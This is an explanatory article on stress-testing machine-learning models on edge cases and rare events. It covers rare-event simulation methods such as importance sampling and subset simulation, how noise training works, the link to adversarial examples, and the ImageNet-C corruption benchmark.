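# Testing machine-learning models on edge cases and rare events: synthetic noise, constructed scenarios and what they show about reliability in use

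## What edge cases and rare events are, and why ordinary tests miss them

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour is learned from examples. Developers collect inputs with known answers, such as street photographs with every pedestrian marked, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to those answers. The model usually does well on photographs that resemble the examples. Developers test it on edge cases and rare events to find out how it performs on other photographs.

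An edge case is an input or situation at the margin of what a system was designed to handle. It often combines conditions that are ordinary on their own, such as fog, dusk and a grey coat. A rare event is one that is unlikely under the conditions of use, whether or not it is hard for the model. Testers probe both with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to be harder or rarer than those of ordinary use. They are often looking for brittleness, a large loss of performance from a change in the input that should matter little. For example, a car camera is brittle if it detects pedestrians on clear days but misses them in a light mist.

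### What an ordinary test score promises

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and judge the model's quality by its score on this held-out set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a score as a kind of contract that guarantees a certain average performance on future data, provided those data come from the same distribution (the same mix of situations, collected in the same way) as the training data. The score can mislead both because it is an average and because it depends on this condition.

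A model's average score can hide poor performance on an important group of cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist then sorted the pneumothorax images by whether they showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax images had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients already being treated and hid the model's weaker performance on untreated patients, for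 whom a missed diagnosis can be life-threatening.

The proviso fails when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. This happens when a pedestrian detector trained in a dry inland city is sold in a foggy port. D'Amour and colleagues add that developers cannot tell from the held-out score which of several models will still work after such a shift. They trained models on the same data with the same code, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes a model's starting values. The models had similar held-out scores but differed on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Two training runs may therefore produce pedestrian detectors with equal held-out scores, only one of which copes with fog.

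It is less clear how wide the spread is in general. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of shifts found in real data, reports scores that varied only slightly more on shifted data than on ordinary data, with an average standard deviation of 2.6% against 2.0%. These averages leave out two data sets where the shifted score is based on a small subgroup. However, the models were trained on data from several sources, and their developers could use a shifted validation set to choose among them. These advantages may explain the small spread, and most developers of the dry-city camera would have had neither.

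### Rare, unfamiliar and hard

Much confusion about edge cases comes from treating three properties of an input as one: being rare in use, being unlike the training data, and being hard for the model. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, found no unified definition and defined an edge case as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention. By that definition, electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared, even though they soon became common. Some engineers use "edge case" only for an extreme value of one condition and "corner case" for an unusual combination of conditions, but many papers use the terms interchangeably.

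A situation that is rare for one driver can be frequent across a fleet. If one driver meets it once in sixty years, it occurs about once a day in a fleet of 22,000 cars. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) cites a definition of a rare situation as one that nobody documented at the design stage but that occurs often enough across a fully deployed fleet to be a problem.

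Being out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, is a separate property, and the term means little without saying how the input differs. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines corner cases entirely by this property, so a corner case stops being one once similar data are added to the training set. This definition is useful for deciding what data to collect next, but it doesn't establish how often the situation occurs or whether the retrained model handles it.

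As for difficulty, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues have figures that pull it apart from rarity. In a set of limb X-rays, images showing metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model's AUC on them was 0.98. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, with an AUC of 0.76. The uncommon kind was easy and the common kind was hard. (Part of the difficulty lay in the labels, which marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.)

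For the camera too, a case can be rare, out-of-distribution or hard without being all three. A pedestrian in carnival costume on a bright day is rare but may be easy to detect. Fog is common in the port but out-of-distribution for a model trained on inland images. A child half hidden by a parked van is common and well represented in the training data, but still hard to detect.

### Making the difficult cases

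Testers can't schedule real fog, so they often simulate it. Simulated fog drawn over clear photographs is a synthetic shift, which is a shift made by altering existing data. Photographs taken in the port are a natural shift, which is found in unaltered data from another place or time, or collected in another way. Simulated fog is also a corruption, because the pedestrian is still in the photograph after the fog is added. A corruption is a change to the input, such as noise, blur or compression, that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

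Corruptions differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters on purpose, usually slightly, so that a particular model makes a mistake. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to each for a model f, an input x and its correct answer y. Corruption robustness is the average probability that f(c(x)) = y over corruptions c, where the weight of each corruption should approximate its frequency in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y when an opponent picks the alteration δ within a small size limit. A model can do well on the first measure, which is an average, and badly on the second, which is a worst case, because corruptions such as weather are not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

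D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three types, which *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) still lists as the common ones. A stratified test compares subgroups of ordinary data, as with the chest drains. A shifted test measures average performance on a changed distribution, such as a thousand fogged photographs. A contrastive test might add fog to a single photograph and check whether the detection disappears.

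A manufactured test case is valid if it could occur in use and has a clear correct answer. If the simulated fog has a texture that no real fog has, a model's failure to detect a pedestrian in it may be little evidence of how the model would perform on the road. If the fog is so thick that no trace of the pedestrian remains in the image, the model can't fairly be expected to detect one from the camera alone.

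### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose the camera fails in one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian. If p is the chance of failure in one test, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0001, a tester who runs 10,000 random tests has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

A run of tests with no failures also puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n tests would have had only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered; *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety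 signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

The bound holds only if the tests are drawn independently from the base distribution, the assumed probabilities of situations in ordinary use. Thirty thousand video frames from one afternoon amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. The bound also applies only to the failure rate across all situations combined. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, 30,000 random tests include about 300 foggy ones, and even if the model passes them all, its failure rate in fog could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 in 100.

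For very safe systems, the amount of testing required becomes impractically large. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the bound to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to 275 million, but the total includes all miles driven, whether or not there were fatal crashes. The evidence also comes from cars already in service, while Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove safety before release.

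Aircraft software must meet a stricter standard. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight and calculated that 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years to produce one expected failure. They calculated that a program that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years if tested at ten inputs a second. Flight-control software receives inputs much more often in use, so its testing can't be sped up as much. A tester must also judge whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

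### Discovering, estimating and repairing

Because of these numbers, testers search for failures instead of waiting for them. But the failures a search finds are not a random sample. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, which engineers call falsification; finding the most likely failure; and estimating the failure probability, which is the chance that the system fails on a situation drawn from the base distribution. The first two tasks serve discovery. The survey does not list repair, but much testing is done for that purpose. Stress testing therefore aims to discover that a failure exists, estimate how often it will occur, and repair it.

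A tester can find a failure of the pedestrian camera by adding simulated fog to a clear photograph until the camera no longer detects the pedestrian. If the image is valid, a single miss disproves the claim that the camera works in fog of that density. But neither one miss nor a long list of them shows how often the camera fails, because the tester went looking for them. Search algorithms make this worse. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that they tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely (the target of adaptive stress testing) or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

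Estimating how often the camera will fail requires knowing how common difficult conditions are, as well as how the camera performs in them. If 1 encounter in 100 happens in fog, 1 in 50 of those happens in dense fog, and the camera misses half the pedestrians in dense fog and no others, the failure probability is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. In a port where dense fog is ten times as common, the same camera's failure probability is 1 in 1,000. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for it, but the frequency of fog still has to come from another source.

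Estimating the probability of failure can also reveal specific failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a tester who maps the distribution of failures will also find individual failures, including the most likely one. This works when the tester can choose the inputs. A count of misses over a year of driving would give a failure rate but wouldn't show whether fog, dusk or grey coats caused the misses.

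The developer might repair the failure through data augmentation, which means adding altered or generated examples to the training data, in this case photographs with simulated fog. If the retrained model passes on new photographs with the same simulated fog, the developer has fixed that failure but still has to test the model on real fog. Any earlier estimate of its reliability no longer applies, because retraining changed the model. Alternatively, the developer could leave the model unchanged and make the car slow down when visibility drops, which may prevent the accident without measuring how often the camera fails.

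Butler and Finelli treat repair as a sequence of different programs, each with its own failure rate. In one experiment they cite, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. This improvement still fell far short of proving the program safe enough to fly. Extrapolating the trend to the reliability that aircraft need, they calculated that finding the last necessary bug would take about 340,000 years.

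### Where the methods came from

Speech researchers were early to test in noise. Varga and Steeneken (1993), in *Assessment for automatic speech recognition*, used a database of recordings to study how added noise affects speech recognisers. The University of Cambridge's *NOISEX-92* page lists voice babble and noise from a factory, fighter jets, a tank and a Volvo. Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, set up comparable tests on a 5,000-word vocabulary. Reliability engineers had meanwhile been running devices until they broke and, since the early 1970s, modelling how software improves as its bugs are removed. Aviation researchers contributed simulation methods. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) cites adaptive stress testing from 2015 and importance sampling for aircraft collision avoidance from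 2016. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard corruption benchmark for image recognition. They credit the speech researchers with prioritising everyday noise over adversarial attacks.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can prove what follows from stated assumptions, as the 3/n bound does, but the result applies to a given system only as far as the assumptions hold for it. A controlled experiment can show that a particular change to the input or training data caused a change in performance, because everything else stayed fixed. Whether the result holds beyond the constructed cases is uncertain. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tested medical-image models trained on images from one scanner and then used on images from another. In one comparison, the models performed better on the new scanner's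 images. The usual image perturbations did not show this improvement, but generated images designed to imitate the change of scanner correctly showed the direction of the change.

Comparison with naturally collected data can show whether models that withstand simulated fog also perform well in the port, and whether they do better there than their ordinary test accuracy would predict. Researchers call accuracy beyond that prediction, under a shift in the data, effective robustness. Natural data seldom isolate a cause, however, because the port differs from the inland city in its streets and light as well as its fog.

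Only observation of deployed systems can count failures across the real mix of conditions, including failures that no tester thought to construct. But it happens after people have been exposed to the risk, and calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the systems were used. Companies must report the crashes of their self-driving vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drove, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

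## What theory says about rare failures and added noise

Developers who want to estimate a failure rate before release usually turn to simulation. The simulator draws a situation from the base distribution, runs the system in it and records whether the system failed. Statisticians have worked out how many runs an estimate needs and how to reduce that number. Separate theoretical work covers how adding noise to the training data changes a model, and what a model's errors on noisy inputs imply about its weakness to adversarial examples.

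### The cost of plain random sampling

Let p be the failure probability and N the number of independent runs. The obvious estimate of p is the share of runs that fail, a method called plain Monte Carlo. Each run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so a single result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N results has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is tiny, the error matters only in proportion to p: an estimate of one in a million, give or take one in a thousand, is worthless. Dividing by p gives a relative error of √((1 − p)/(Np)). Setting this equal to a target e, and treating 1 − p as 1, gives

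N ≈ 1/(p e²).

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) use this result in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* to explain why simulated driving needs a more efficient method. If p is one in a million and the target error is 10%, the formula gives 100 million runs, which would take a single computer more than three years at one second per run.

The expected number of failures, Np, equals 1/e², so a 10% error takes about 100 observed failures, however rare failures are. Measuring a rate this precisely takes about 33 times as many runs as using the 3/n rule to show that it is below the same level. The 10% is one standard deviation, so roughly one estimate in three will be further off. For 95% confidence, the tester multiplies N by 1.96², or about 3.84. For American road deaths and a 20% error, this gives Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles.

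### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs a tester needs. Suppose 1 encounter in 100 happens in fog, and the pedestrian camera fails in 1 foggy encounter in 100 and never in clear air. The overall failure probability is then 1 in 10,000, and plain sampling needs a million runs to estimate it with a 10% error. A tester could instead place half of the simulated encounters in fog. Fog is then 50 times as common as on the road, so each failure is counted as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is still right on average, and it reaches the same precision in about 20,000 runs.

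In general, let f(x) be the probability density of situation x under the base distribution and q(x) its density under the tester's sampler. Each failure gets the weight f(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N. q(x) must be above zero wherever a failure is possible, because weighting cannot correct for situations the sampler never draws.

The perfect sampler draws only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in use, so that q(x) = f(x)/p for every failing x. Every weight then equals p, and one run gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing p, so practical methods all approximate it.

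Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. For example, a system might have one input, X, that follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and fail when X is above 5. The probability of failure is about 2.9 in 10 million, so plain sampling needs about 350 million draws for a 10% error. If the draws come from a normal distribution centred at 5 instead, half of them fail. A draw at x then has the weight e^(12.5 − 5x), which is about 3.7 in a million at x = 5 and 2.5 in 100 million at x = 6.

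To find the number of draws, let R be the average squared result of a single draw divided by the square of the average result. The relative error is then √((R − 1)/N), so N = (R − 1)/e². For plain sampling R is 1/p. For the shifted sampler, multiplying out the bell curves gives

R = e²⁵ × P(X > 10) / P(X > 5)² ≈ 6.7,

and so N ≈ 5.7/0.01, or about 570 draws. If the threshold moves from 5 to 6, where the probability is about one in a billion, plain sampling needs about 100 billion draws and a sampler centred at 6 about 690.

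This example is unusually easy because the tester knows where the failures are and has only one input to shift. With many inputs, the weights become erratic. Suppose a simulation has 1,000 more inputs unrelated to the failure, and a badly fitted sampler shifts each of them by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each shift multiplies R by e^0.01, and together they multiply it by e^10, or about 22,000. A few draws with huge weights then determine the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted which inputs their sampler could change partly for this reason.

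### Searching for the failures while estimating

In practice the tester doesn't know in advance where to centre the sampler. The cross-entropy method finds out by stages. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing, such as the shortest time to collision, because a bare pass or fail gives no direction to search in. O'Kelly and colleagues use this version:

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current sampler, which can start out as the base distribution.
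2. Run the system in each of them and record the score.
3. Set a temporary failure threshold so that a fixed share of the batch, usually between 1% and 20%, counts as failing. Once that share goes past the real failure threshold, use the real one.
4. Weight the situations beyond the threshold by f(x)/q(x) and refit the sampler to them.
5. Repeat until real failures are common, then draw a fresh batch and compute the weighted estimate.

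The name comes from the fourth step, which picks the distribution from a chosen family that has the smallest cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, relative to the ideal sampler for the current threshold.

The normal example shows how quickly this can work. Let the family be bell curves of standard deviation 1, and let the top 10% of each batch count as failing. In the first batch the threshold falls at 1.28, and the average of a standard normal variable above 1.28 is 1.75, so the sampler moves to 1.75. The next thresholds are 3.04 and 4.60, which move the centre to 3.32 and then to 4.80. In the fourth batch more than 10% of the draws lie above 5, so the real threshold applies and the centre settles at about 5.19. (These are the values for very large batches; small ones scatter around them.)

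Subset simulation also works in stages but avoids the large weights. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), an introduction to the method, describes its central idea as breaking a rare event into a sequence of nested events that are each less rare. If F₁ contains F₂, which contains F₃, and so on down to the real failure F₆, then

P(F₆) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅).

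The probability of a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps of about one in ten each. The tester runs, say, 1,000 random situations, keeps the 100 that came closest to failure, and uses the score of the hundredth as the first threshold. The tester then needs 1,000 situations beyond that threshold, in the proportions in which the base distribution would produce them. To get them, the tester makes small random changes to the 100 survivors, in sequences known as Markov chains. The tester accepts or rejects each change using a rule based on the base distribution, and always rejects a change that takes the situation back across the threshold. The tester then keeps the closest 100 again and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the situations are real failures.

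If the situations at each step were independent, each step would add 9/N to the squared relative error, where N is now the number of runs per step. Six steps would add 54/N, so reaching a 10% relative error would take 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in all, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The true number of runs is higher because each situation in a chain resembles the one before it and so adds less information.

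Engineers have used these estimators in driving simulators, and researchers have since adapted them to text generators. In both uses, the savings depend on the scores leading the search to all the failures that matter, an assumption that the arithmetic above leaves out.

### Failure regions that the search never reaches

If the system that fails when X is above 5 also fails when X is below −4, its true failure probability is roughly 110 times that of the first region alone, because X falls below −4 with a probability of about 32 in a million. A tester who knows only about the first region and samples around 5 will almost certainly never see the second, since only about one draw in 10¹⁹ falls below −4. After 570 draws, the tester reports a failure probability of 2.9 in 10 million with an error of about 10%.

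Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this happens in general for a normal variable with failure regions on both sides and a sampler centred on one of them. The estimate settles close to the probability of the region that the sampler covers. The measured spread of the results also stays small, so the usual check for a bad estimate does not detect the error. Importance sampling is still unbiased here, meaning that the average over infinitely many repetitions would be correct. But that average depends on a kind of draw that occurs once in 10¹⁹ and has a weight of over 100 trillion, and a test of any practical size would almost certainly miss it.

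Adaptive methods are meant to find the failure regions themselves, but they can fail to do so. Arief and colleagues tried several on an artificial two-input problem. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the two main failure regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though its reported error was mostly under 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two bell curves did well, but choosing two requires knowing or guessing how many regions there are.

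*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) attributes the problem to greedy search, which always favours whatever looks best at the moment. One of its test cases has two normally distributed inputs, and the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. About 99% of the failure probability comes from the first. But the score improves quickly as the second input rises from 0 to 2 and then levels off, whereas raising the first input hardly changes the score until that input passes 3.5. A method that keeps the best-scoring situations therefore tends to keep those where the second input is high. In 100 repetitions of sequential importance sampling, another relative of subset simulation, the estimates formed two clusters, one from the runs that found the more likely failure region and one from the runs that missed it.

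When the results of repeated runs form two clusters, the tester can at least see that something is wrong. There is no such sign when every run misses the same region. This is very likely in a second example from Kinnear and DiazDelaO, where the score gets worse before it gets better on the way to the most probable failures. Gao and Karniadakis (2025) measured a milder case in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*. They ran a standard cross-entropy method 50 times on a problem with three failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. In the rarest setting, the runs differed from each other by only about 7%, but their average was 24% away from the true value. Repeating a simulation measures its random error, which doesn't include the error from consistently overlooking a region.

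### Remedies and what they assume

Gao and Karniadakis address this by searching more widely at first. Their sampler starts with a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme situations much more often than a bell curve, and gradually changes to a light-tailed one as it approaches the failures. It also starts with 20 components and drops those it doesn't need, so the tester doesn't have to guess the number of regions. On the same three-region problem, the average estimate was 8% off instead of 24%. But the method works only if the early, wide draws reach each important region, which isn't guaranteed.

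Kinnear and DiazDelaO instead stop the search from returning to places it has already explored, an idea they take from evolutionary algorithms. When the search reaches a new situation, the algorithm also tests the situation halfway between it and each one found earlier. If the halfway point is further from failure than both ends, the algorithm treats them as belonging to different regions. Otherwise it rejects the new situation and looks elsewhere. This check takes little computation and works with many inputs, but checking only one midpoint can give the wrong result when a region's boundary is irregular. The method also requires inputs that are normally distributed or that the tester can convert to that form. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) addresses the same problem by combining subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling.

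Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a neural network on a first batch of runs to outline the failure region, enlarge the outline until it must contain every failure, and estimate the probability of the enlarged region. An error in the outline then makes the answer too high, which is the safer direction. The guarantee that the region contains every failure depends on a condition they call orthogonal monotonicity: if the system fails in one situation, it also fails in any situation that is at least as extreme in every input. A run that passes then proves that all milder situations are safe too. This condition is plausible for a braking system facing shorter gaps and higher speeds, but it may not hold for a camera. A pedestrian could be harder to see at dusk than in full darkness, when the headlights provide the contrast.

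A year later, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, gave up the guarantee in exchange for an estimate closer to the true value. They use the network's outline of the failure region without adjusting it and place one bell curve at each of the most likely failure points. The method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling for a 10% error, and more than 600 times fewer on a traffic-sign classifier. It assumes that inputs are normally distributed and that the outline is accurate, but the network is unlikely to outline a failure region correctly if the first batch of samples contained no examples from it.

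A cruder precaution, which needs no assumption about where the failures are, is to draw a tenth of the situations from the base distribution and the rest from the specialised sampler. No weight can then exceed 10, so a failure in an unexpected place can't greatly inflate the estimate. But the tester still has to encounter such a failure. In the example with failures below −4, a 95% chance of seeing even one takes about 950,000 draws, compared with the 570 that seemed to be enough. The other remedies need fewer draws because they assume something about the shape of the failure region, and a tester should be able to justify that assumption for the system being tested.

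### Noise as a penalty on steep responses

Adding random noise to a photograph takes far less work than simulating an entire drive. By the early 1990s, developers were training neural networks on noisy inputs because the networks then often did better on new data. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that the noise in effect adds a penalty for roughness, known as Tikhonov regularisation, to the training objective. This penalty makes training favour smooth functions over jagged ones that fit every data point.

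The argument is short for a model with one input x, an output y(x) and a correct answer t. Training minimises the average of (y(x) − t)². Now add random noise ξ to the input, with mean zero and a small variance η². For small ξ,

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″,

where y′ is the slope of the model's response and y″ its curvature. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise removes the terms in ξ alone, because its mean is zero, and leaves

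(y − t)² + η²(y′)² + η²(y − t)y″.

The first term is the ordinary error. The last term can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out. At the minimum, the model's output nearly equals the average correct answer for each input, so y − t averages to nearly zero. This leaves the ordinary error plus η²(y′)², a penalty on the square of the slope. With several inputs, the penalty adds up the squared slopes for all of them.

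For instance, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the squared error of a model whose output rises by 3 for each unit of input. If the output rises by only 0.5, the noise adds 0.0025. Training therefore flattens the response wherever steepness isn't needed to fit the data. Bishop found a similar penalty for models that output probabilities and train on the cross-entropy error, but there each squared slope is divided by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability. A given slope therefore adds about 25 times as much to the penalty where the model predicts 99% as where it predicts 50%.

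The equivalence holds for a flexible model with plenty of data when the noise is small, averages zero and is independent from one input to the next. Simulated fog breaks at least two of these conditions because it lightens whole areas of the picture together, so the changes are not independent and do not average zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a model trained on pixel noise will work well in fog. It also does not establish that a smoother model is better. Too strong a penalty smooths away differences needed for accurate predictions, and only experiments can show whether a given amount of noise helps.

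### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Noise is also useful as a test. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connected a model's error rate on randomly noisy images with the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount, with standard deviation s, to each of these numbers. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is itself normal with standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. The error rate μ is therefore the chance that a normal variable exceeds d/s. Solving for the distance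 gives

d = −s Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it converts a probability into the number of standard deviations at which the lower tail has that probability. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33. With s = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.23 away.

For an image of n numbers, random noise with standard deviation s has a typical length of s√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the length is about 39 when s is 0.1. A model that gets 99% of such noisy images right has an error at a distance of about 0.23 from the original image, about 170 times closer than the typical noisy image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an opponent who spreads a change of length 0.23 evenly over the picture alters each value by about 0.0006, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Random noise almost never produces this change, because nearly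 all of its length lies in directions that don't affect the model's answer.

The formula also shows that the boundary moves slowly as the error rate in noise falls. At the same noise level, reducing the rate from 1% to one in a million moves the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.48. Moving it to 1 would require an error rate below 1 in 10²³, which no one could check by random sampling.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly nudging the image in the direction that most increased the model's error. On two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the predicted line, though individual images could be well off it. For one ImageNet photograph of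 a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest image misclassified as a miniature poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search could aim for any wrong answer, it found an error at 0.024.

A second result in the paper needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem of geometry, implies that if a model gets a share μ of noisy images wrong, at least half of the noisy images lie within −s Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. But the guarantee covers only noisy images. For the clean image, which matters more to most users, the evidence is that measurements agree with the flat-boundary formula.

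Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples need no special explanation, since a model that makes some errors in noise should also be expected to make errors close to the original input. They also suggest testing in noise as an easy check on proposed defences. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken gave no improvement in Gaussian noise either. The check isn't conclusive, because one model trained to recognise handwritten digits resisted small adversarial changes without getting better in noise. That model's decision boundary was far from flat.

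### Where the mathematics stops applying

All these estimates depend on the assumed base distribution, and O'Kelly and colleagues say theirs is meaningful only to the extent that testers can learn that distribution from data. Small errors in the distribution can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. If X has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the chance that it exceeds 5 is nearly ten times as high. Running more simulations does not reduce this error. However, testers can check how much the estimate changes under a different base distribution by reweighting the existing runs, provided those runs cover the situations that the new distribution makes likely.

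Many edge cases are combinations of conditions, and how often those conditions coincide is especially uncertain. If fog and dusk each occur in 1 encounter in 100, they coincide in 1 in 10,000 when they are independent, but in 1 in 100 when fog forms only at dusk. A tester with separate records of fog and daylight can't tell which case applies, and the estimated failure probability may differ by a factor of 100 between them.

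The results about noise have a different limit because they measure a change by its length in pixel values. Suppose the pedestrian fills 5,000 pixels and swaps a dark coat for a lighter one, which shifts every colour value there by 0.3. This change has a length of about 37, close to the 39 of typical noise with s = 0.1. But that noise moves the image only about 0.1 in any one direction, so training on it gives a model no examples of anything like a coordinated shift of 37. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise lowered accuracy in heavy simulated fog.

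The length of a change also doesn't indicate whether it alters an image's meaning. Changing a 3 into an 8 on a distant speed-limit sign might alter ten pixels, a change of length 4 or 5. This is far smaller than the noise, but it changes the correct answer, so a model smooth enough to ignore it would misread the sign.

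## Experiments that corrupt the test data

Testers corrupt the inputs of a test set and compare the model's accuracy on the original and corrupted versions. They have to measure how a particular model performs in fog or through a dirty lens because they can't predict it from theory.

### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A program alters each photograph in 15 ways. Three add different kinds of noise. Four imitate the blur from a badly focused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a fast zoom. Four add snow, frost, fog or brightness. The last four change the contrast, stretch small regions, reduce the picture to coarse pixels or compress the file. Each corruption has five levels, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set, or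 3.75 million images. Real fog varies even at a fixed density, so the program generates a new fog pattern for every photograph.

Developers are not supposed to train on the 15 corruptions, because the score would then overestimate how well the model handles corruptions in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four others, including speckle noise and mud or rain spattered on the lens, that developers can use to check their progress.

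The score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

Dividing a model's error rate on each corruption by AlexNet's keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise but 56.5% of brightened ones. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

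ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has an error rate of 23.9% on clean images. With Gaussian noise, its error rate averages about 71%. Dividing that by AlexNet's 88.6% on the same noise gives a corruption error of 80%. ResNet-50's corruption error is lowest for brightness, at 57%, and highest for glass blur, at 89%. The average across all 15 corruptions is 76.7%.

ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, so this improvement may not mean that corruption affects it less. To separate the effect of corruption from clean accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error from its error at every severity before dividing. The resulting relative corruption error compares how many percentage points of accuracy the two models lose. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% to 71%, or about 47 points, and AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, or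 about 45 points. The ratio is 104%, and the average over all 15 corruptions is 105.0%.

| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
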